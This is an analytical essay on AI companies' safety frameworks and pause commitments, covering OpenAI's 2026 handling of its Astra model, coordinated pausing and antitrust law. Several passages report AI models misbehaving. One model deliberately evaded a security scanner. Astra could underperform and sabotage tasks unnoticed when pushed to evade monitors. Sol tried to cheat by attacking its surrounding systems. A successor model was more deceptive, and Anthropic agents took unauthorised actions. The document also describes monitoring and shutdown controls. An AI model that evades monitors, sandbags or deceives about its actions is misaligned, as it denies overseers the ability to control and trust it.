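The scale gives companies and regulators a common way to state a security outcome. Both SL3 and ASL-3 cover organised criminals, but ASL-3 leaves out many insiders. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Companies don't publish their levels, so this was one person's impression.

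RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible", which Anthropic quoted when it rewrote its policy, dates from 2024. Part of the problem is that a model has to be connected to the internet to serve customers. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the RAND researchers considered it infeasible to protect such a model from the most capable attackers.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware, and warns that companies must begin now if they want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Such long lead times are a problem for a conditional promise, because a company may have to start work long before its models reach the threshold. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in November 2026, capability would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A company that needed two years to build a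 secure facility would therefore have to start when its models' capability was about a hundredth of the threshold. For safeguards that take this long, a drafter should use a construction deadline or a very early trigger.

A developer that secures its model weights can still leak the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the original report, points out that an employee could reveal some of this knowledge in a short conversation. A rival who learns enough could train a similar model without stealing the weights.

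### Safeguards left for later

Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. As those models came closer, it considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it turned some of the higher requirements, including SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that it did not lower its existing safeguards.

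Google DeepMind's 2024 framework drew on RAND's levels for its list of security options but left the choice of safeguards case by case. The company said it intended to match safeguards to thresholds in a later version. Until then, it could have chosen the weakest option on its list without breaking a promise.

It is reasonable to leave the details of a safeguard open when nobody knows what will work. A drafter can still state at the start what outcome the safeguard must achieve and which attacker it must withstand, and require the company to choose its measures before it trains a model that might need them. The commitment then leaves much less undefined than if the whole level were blank.

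Current frameworks differ in how much they specify about safeguards. Anthropic now distinguishes between safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and those it thinks the whole industry needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies the outcome safeguards must achieve, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

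OpenAI had to turn this wording into measures in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical" for cyber capabilities. It applied stronger encryption to the weights, isolated the testing environments, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, mainly covers its publicly released models and extends to internal use only in some cases.

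METR quotes some very general wording from other companies' frameworks. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold, and G42 promises "strict, proactive measures". An outsider would need a more detailed standard to decide whether either company had done enough. Pistillo found that critics were already calling the early frameworks too vague to verify.

### Models that anyone can download

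A company can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so some outcome requirements are very hard for an open model to meet. According to a footnote to ASL-3, its attack tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if a company releases the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training. The same applies if a company keeps the weights but lets untrusted users retrain the model without supervision. ASL-3 also requires monitoring and prompt repairs, neither of which works on downloaded copies. The standard may therefore rule out open release implicitly. Drafters should state such a restriction plainly, as Karnofsky does when he suggests a rule that a model with the weapons-adviser capability "cannot be released as an open model".

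Developers could keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. This safeguard could still work after the weights are released, because users would have no refusal to undo. But Karnofsky points out that developers may struggle to find all the relevant data, and that removing it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. If they missed something, they might have to repeat an expensive training run. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model were not well established when he wrote in 2024. Users might also be able to train the model on the missing material, so testers would have to try this before release.

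An open release also needs a larger safety buffer than a closed one, because the buffer has to cover improvements that other people make later. Before releasing the weights, a company could offer the model through its own service for several months while outside testers try to retrain it and give it better tools. If they found a dangerous capability, the company could still keep the weights private.

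## Deciding what stops until the safeguards are ready

A model can reach a threshold months before the company has finished the safeguards it promised. "Pause" can mean anything from postponing a launch to deleting the model, so a commitment to pause has to specify which activities stop and under what condition they can resume.

### Four things a company can stop

Holding back a public release costs the company sales but lets its research continue. Outsiders can check it easily, because they can see whether a product has launched. It prevents misuse by customers, but not theft of the model's weights or harm during testing.

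Stopping internal deployment also limits what the model can do inside the company. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks, after the model got round a security scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so deliberately. Each of the model's steps had looked acceptable on its own, so the company rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions. A halt like this can hold back an AI company's research, because its own researchers rely on the newest models. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model rated "High" for cyber capabilities needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but the company doesn't define "large-scale".

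A commitment to halt training has to specify which training. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of data, then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. A company could truthfully say it had paused training if it stopped one large RL run but carried on with many smaller ones, or if it stopped only the runs in which the model can use tools.

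The most drastic option is to delete the weights. This removes the risk of theft, but the company would have to repeat the training to get the model back. Karnofsky's example in his Carnegie Endowment primer goes this far. A company could instead encrypt the weights and keep them on an isolated system until its security is good enough, though the clause would have to specify whether that is allowed.

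Drafters also need to decide what may continue. A ban on all work with the model would stop the tests that show whether the new safeguards work. But those tests can be dangerous, especially when evaluators switch off the model's usual restrictions. A sensible exemption would cover safety work that already meets the stricter security requirements.

### How the frameworks word the halt

The three best-known frameworks have taken different approaches, and both Anthropic and OpenAI changed theirs within two years.

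| Framework | What stops | What ends or avoids the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scaling, the release of new models, or both | The company can meet the safety requirements for the model's level |
| Anthropic, late 2024 and 2025 | Training of models at least as capable as the one that needs stronger security; if temporary measures fail, also release and storage | The required safeguards are in place |
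| OpenAI, 2023 | Release if the risk after safeguards is above "medium"; further development if it is above "high" | Safeguards bring the risk down to the permitted level |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release of a "High" model; further development of a "Critical" one | For release, safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk; for development, a specified "Critical" standard |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Further deployment or development | Suitable safeguards, or additional protocols in place of a halt |

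Google DeepMind's clause was the easiest to satisfy without stopping anything. If a model triggered an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company could put work on hold or adopt other measures, such as more precise tests. A warning therefore never automatically led to a pause, which might be reasonable for a model well below the dangerous level. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews, previously required only before external launches, to some large-scale internal deployments.

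Anthropic's first version also let the company either stop scaling or just delay a release. Under the later versions, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, as long as these gave the same level of protection. Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights only if such measures were inadequate, which it expected to do rarely. This clause lapsed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

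OpenAI's 2023 version was in principle the simplest to apply, because what was allowed depended on a single score for the remaining risk. But that score was hard to produce. OpenAI repeated the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, a method it described as flawed in its 2025 change log. It replaced this with a separate assessment of each safeguard and removed the "low" and "medium" levels. A release now depends on whether the company's leaders think the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, rather than on bringing the model's risk down to a named level.

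For development, the 2025 wording looks stricter. If a model reaches "Critical" in any category, the guideline is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't yet put them in place. A separate passage fills most of this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. But the framework details security controls only for "High" models. OpenAI left the Critical standard for later and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

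### The Astra case

OpenAI had to apply this wording to Astra in August 2026. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first by a leading AI company because of what its own model could do.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Astra.

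OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened security around Astra and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, while work that already met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

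OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

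The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, its first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

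In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Separate classifiers and monitoring were meant to catch what the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

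OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being noticed. OpenAI had seen these problems mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise broke security rules less often than Sol. But monitoring was one of the safeguards that had allowed training to resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research showing that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had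 designed its training to reduce it.

### Did OpenAI do what it had promised?

The April 2025 framework was still in use. OpenAI had confirmed in its separate governance framework of May 2026 that it would keep using the older document for the most serious risks. The older document's requirements for a Critical model can therefore be compared with what the company reported doing.

| Text in force | What OpenAI reported | Assessment |
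|---|---|---|
| Additional safeguards during development for models that have reached, or are forecast to reach, Critical | Stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, starting before it confirmed the rating | Met, on the company's account |
| "Halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard | A pause on work that missed the new requirements, while other Astra training continued | Narrow reading |
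| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release | A judgement on 1 September that they did, and release two days later | Met, in the company's judgement |
| An expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical | A statement on 18 August that it would revise the framework | Not met by the time of that statement |

OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it had a firm finding. The framework did not require it to disclose the doubt at once, so it could have kept testing for another month without telling anyone. The company also accepted what it described as "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

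The halt is harder to assess. Three parts of the framework support the narrow reading. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI didn't confirm that the model had done so until 1 September. The halt also ends once the company has specified a suitable standard, and OpenAI could argue that its new security requirements were that standard. Finally, under the framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and stopping only the insecure work fits that description.

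Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected all training of the model to stop, at least for a while. On 18 August OpenAI was still in the early stages of implementing its new requirements, and it had not published a general standard for Critical models. If a list of controls in an announcement counts as a standard, a company can end the halt on the day it begins. The framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that are only forecast to reach Critical, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was free to continue until it had confirmed the rating.

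The narrow reading may still have been safe. If the danger came from insecure systems, moving the work to secure ones dealt with it, and stopping the rest would have added little. But if the danger was that further training would make Astra more capable, secure systems would help only while they could contain the stronger model. OpenAI's wording doesn't distinguish between these two reasons to stop. A drafter who wants a complete halt should write that the model may not be trained further, while one who wants what OpenAI did should write that each activity may resume when it meets a published list of requirements.

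Outsiders can't tell how much the threshold slowed OpenAI down. The company didn't publish what proportion of Astra's training it paused, or how much training remained when it reached its finding. If Astra was almost finished, a pause would have caused little delay. The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back didn't directly delay the version it released in September.

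Even the cause of the two-week pause is unclear. On 18 August OpenAI attributed its slowdown both to the Astra finding and to its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, but on 1 September it described the two weeks only as a response to the break-in. The dates suggest that the second account is closer to the truth. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August, and eleven days later it was already referring to the two weeks in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it had started by 4 August, before that conclusion. So the threshold may have led to the paused workloads and the extra monitoring, but not to the pause that got the most attention. *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian-language report in The Insider that cites the *Guardian*, says OpenAI would not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when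 it would return to its normal pace.

The framework also leaves the main decisions inside the company. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. Most of the experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the pause. One of those quoted, the security company owner John Strand, objected that AI companies had warned others more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed but had not adopted them themselves. A pause clause could reduce this distrust by requiring the company to publish the start date, the activities it stopped and the reason for resuming each one.

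### Pauses that no threshold triggered

OpenAI's most complete halt of 2026 followed a configuration error, not a capability rating. On 20 September, the error gave a research model in training limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. The model had been working on a search task and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In August, by contrast, it had continued some work on a model that might be Critical.

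A practical reason for the difference is that a containment failure can affect every model that uses the same systems, so a company has to stop all of them until it has found the fault. A capability rating applies to one model and doesn't show which of its activities are unsafe. Incidents can also reveal problems that a capability test isn't designed to find. The September model, for example, got through a gap that the company had left open, which didn't require Critical cyber skills.

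OpenAI's public condition for restarting was too loose for outsiders to check. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The changes OpenAI made were more definite. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment.

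OpenAI also made it easier to stop work quickly. Each research job now needs permission from a central system, called Control Room, before a model can produce more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. The system already covered frontier research in November, and OpenAI was extending it to other work. A company that promises to halt training needs a system like this, because it can't keep the promise if it doesn't know which jobs are running.

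OpenAI had already adopted a small pause clause for individual training runs in August. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause it unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike this rule, the wording for Critical models sets no deadline and does not make stopping the default when the evidence is unclear.

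A company may also hold back a model that is safe enough on every capability threshold but behaves badly. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the September model. It was more persistent at completing tasks, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its actions. A commitment that covers only dangerous abilities would not have required this decision. Drafters worried about misaligned models need a second condition for release, such as a minimum result on tests of honesty and obedience to security rules.

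Anthropic's pauses in the summer also followed incidents. In August, when OpenAI reported its slowdown, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had already stopped some work after its agents took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own evaluations. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most RL had resumed by 1 September, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

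Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before it could return to its previous job. This is a useful addition to a pause because it gives people who want to return to product work a reason to finish the safeguards. The incentive works only if the criteria are demanding and the product teams don't decide whether they have met them.

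### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and no capability threshold required it. In the essay announcing the delay, he argued that developers needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of conditional promise, but its trigger is the company's own belief, so no test result could show that Anthropic had to act on it.

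Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, modeled the six-week delay in training and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which is about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay.

Delaying one training run doesn't stop the research that will improve it, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. To use invented numbers, a company that kept working at 94 percent of its usual pace for 42 days would lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06). It could make up some of that later if the extra research produced a better training method. The delay also applied only to Anthropic, so if a competitor was going to develop the dangerous capability first, changing Anthropic's schedule would not affect when that capability first appeared.

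If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as in METR's figures, a full six-week postponement would leave models about 23 percent less capable on any given date than they would otherwise be. A postponement of 2 to 3 days would make a difference of less than 2 percent, far too small for a test to detect. The forecast of 2 to 3 days depends on the model's assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even 9 days would be a small part of six weeks.

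The estimate measures only one possible benefit, though. A pause clause exists mainly to prevent a company from having a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. Suppose a security team needs six more weeks to finish protecting the systems that will hold a new model's weights. If pretraining starts on time, an intruder could steal an early version during those weeks. Delaying the start by six weeks avoids that risk, even if it postpones the first appearance of dangerous capabilities anywhere in the world by only two days.

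A company should therefore be able to say what it will finish during a delay. Anthropic's "at least six weeks" sets a minimum that outsiders can check against the date training begins, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular improvement in security or alignment by then. OpenAI's hold on its largest run came with new requirements and no published end date. A clause could combine the two by setting a minimum period and keeping the run on hold until the company had met the listed requirements.

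## Allowing for competitors who make no such promise

Anthropic's six-week delay did not oblige OpenAI or Google to wait. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and its customers can move to a rival whose model may be just as dangerous. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

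Stopping alone might increase the risk. The 2023 essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* considers a pause on large training runs in the West while factories keep producing computing hardware. Developers could then catch up faster once the pause ended, and some work might move to countries with laxer rules. Anthropic also argues that careful developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research, and that those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This conclusion suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, but the value of a pause does depend on how rivals react.

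### Two companies that can hold or proceed

Suppose companies A and B are each close to building a model that they can't yet make safe. Each can hold until its safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The invented scores below combine a company's profits with the harm it expects to suffer if something goes wrong, and a higher score is better.

| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
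| A proceeds | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

A scores one point more by proceeding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Without promises, both therefore proceed and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held.

Now suppose A makes a promise and B learns of it before choosing. If A promises to hold unconditionally, B scores 3 by holding and 4 by proceeding, so it proceeds. A ends up with 0, and the public still faces B's unsafe model.

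If A instead promises to match B, it holds only while it can see that B is holding. B can no longer get ahead by proceeding, because A would proceed too and B would score 1. B therefore holds, and both companies score 3.

With an escape clause, A holds from the start but may proceed once B does. The result is the same if A reacts at once. If A is slow to notice, B has the lead to itself for some fraction *f* of the race, and its average score is:

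4f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 3f

This is more than 3 when *f* is above two-thirds. In a 12-month race, the escape clause therefore deters B only if A would notice and respond within eight months.

The two conditional promises differ most when A can't see what B is doing. Under the matching promise, A proceeds because it has no proof that B is holding, and B then has no reason to hold either. Under the escape clause, A keeps holding because it has no proof that B is proceeding. This works well if B is holding too, but A scores 0 if B is proceeding in secret.

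The best promise also depends on what B wants. If B feared a catastrophe so much that it valued proceeding alone at only 2, it would hold whenever it was sure that A would hold. The simplest way for A to reassure B would then be an unconditional promise to hold.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more general model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with a rival may do more good than refining the wording of a promise.

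### When every company's share looks small

A company may also argue that it needn't hold back because its marginal risk, the amount its own model adds to the risk from everyone else's, is small. Suppose five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can say that its own two points make little difference when the others add eight. If all five proceed on this reasoning, they add ten points in total, and the eight that each company treats as given come from four others making the same argument.

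Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a rival's model is unavoidable once anyone can download it, but not before the rival has decided to release it, and the rival may be watching Anthropic as it makes that decision.

The reply is that one company's restraint can't remove the others' share. If one of the five stops, the total falls from ten points to eight at best. If its customers and staff move to the other four, and each of those adds 2.5 points instead of two, the total is back at ten and the company that stopped has given up its business without making anyone safer. But nobody can measure a change of half a point, so a company that wants to proceed can easily persuade itself that stopping would achieve nothing.

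The calculation assumes that the companies' risks add up, which is not true of every danger. Someone seeking advice on a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards. Once such a model is available, a second adds little risk, so a company that holds back alone prevents little harm. The risks of accidents do add up, because a rival's poor containment does not reduce the damage if a company's own AI agents break out of a test. The marginal-risk argument is therefore much stronger for misuse of a capability that is already widely available than for harm from misaligned models.

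### How the escape clauses changed

METR proposed an escape clause in 2023, and companies have since written their own with different triggers and conditions.

| Text | What releases the company | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' continued scaling creates unacceptable risk | Exhaust other ways to prevent it; admit openly that its own scaling is unsafe; seek limits on all developers |
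| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments; explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes, or will imminently pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for US government action |
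| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not increase |

METR's sample clause, which Karnofsky reproduces in his Carnegie Endowment primer, would have made it uncomfortable for a company to proceed. It describes the situation as "dire" and commits the company to seek the US government's input and keep testing for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's own shorter version has none of these conditions, and even a rival with excellent safeguards could trigger it by coming close to overtaking the company.

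Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its clause. The 2023 version covered a desperate defence against a reckless actor, while the 2024 version could apply to an ordinary commercial competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. The clause was in a footnote, but it made all the company's safeguard commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The same concern about competitors was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy in 2026.

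The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports the exception in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The exception's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but can't easily check a forecast that a rival is about to cross a threshold. The condition that overall risk must not increase is less clear. If OpenAI measures the increase from before the rival's release, it could hardly ever use the exception, because the rival has already raised the total. If it measures from after the release, it has to show only that its own weaker safeguards add no further risk, which is the marginal-risk argument again.

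Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, the company may release a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal review finds that safeguards have brought the added likelihood of severe harm down to an acceptable level. This test doesn't mention competitors. DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Because both baselines are fixed, a company that wants to allow for competitors has to do so openly, by using an exception.

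### Keeping the exception honest

Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Drafters can't remove this incentive, but they can make the clause hard to use quietly or on weak evidence.

Anthropic's current policy sets useful reporting requirements for cases where the company finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by its own marginal risk. The company must then report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

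Developers will often have poor information about their competitors, as Anthropic acknowledges. A drafter could limit the exception to models that rivals have already released, which outsiders can test. For unreleased models, the commitment could require an external evaluator to confirm that the rival's model has the capability and lacks the safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve its risk reports. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether its role is major. A stricter clause would require the board's approval whenever the company relies on a competitor's behaviour to justify weaker safeguards.

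The company should also give public notice before it proceeds. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports every three to six months, and at the pace METR measured in 2026, models' capability could double between reports. The notice should name the safeguard the company is relaxing and state when the exception will end, for example when the rival adopts comparable protection.

Finally, some safeguards should stay in place whatever competitors do. Anthropic's policy sets a minimum by promising to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Any such minimum should include security for model weights. Karnofsky's primer warns that a careless developer could also gain an advantage by stealing a model, so a company that relaxed its security because of a reckless rival might help that rival.

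Anthropic's policy also contains two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its AI-research threshold. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall reduction in risk.

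Neither promise applies if a single rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to. These promises have the same weakness as the matching promise in the two-company example, because the company has to delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals.

### Pausing together

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone by agreeing to stop together. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to do this, called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes the scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers then investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume work once it meets agreed safety thresholds. This is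 an if-then commitment with a shared trigger, since one company's test result can stop work at the others.

In the simplest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This creates little legal risk but doesn't stop a company from carrying on. A formal agreement would bind the companies more firmly. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

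Any of these versions would work better if companies could check on one another. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wants an agreement to include companies in several countries and to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. But compliance is difficult to check because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

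In the United States, a formal pause could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them, and a coordinated pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which an engineering association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. Courts might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

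Firm commitments, duties to notify other companies, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they also make the legal problem worse because they help to prove that the competitors made an agreement. Using a common auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. He sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could clarify when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause. Both agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

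### The antitrust dispute of 2026

The legal question became more urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei wrote that the government needn't take part in the discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

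Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. He and Amodei may disagree less than this suggests. A company can improve its own security, admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without an agreement with its competitors, but it needs one to set a joint limit on the pace of development. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect companies that later agreed to such a limit.

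On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They cite the public statements of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

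The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case therefore depends heavily on whether the companies made an agreement. Publicly supporting an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract with limits, dates and penalties would be, but a court could still infer one from what the companies said and did.

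Some critics object to a joint slowdown on commercial grounds. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic and other established companies, because newer ones would struggle to afford to comply with the regulations. A waiver could partly address this concern if it applied only to specified dangers, required a public record of the discussions and expired on a fixed date. Felstead also wants any exemption to include conditions that stop companies using it as cover for ordinary collusion. However, the political prospects are poor, since President Trump publicly rejected the calls for regulation.

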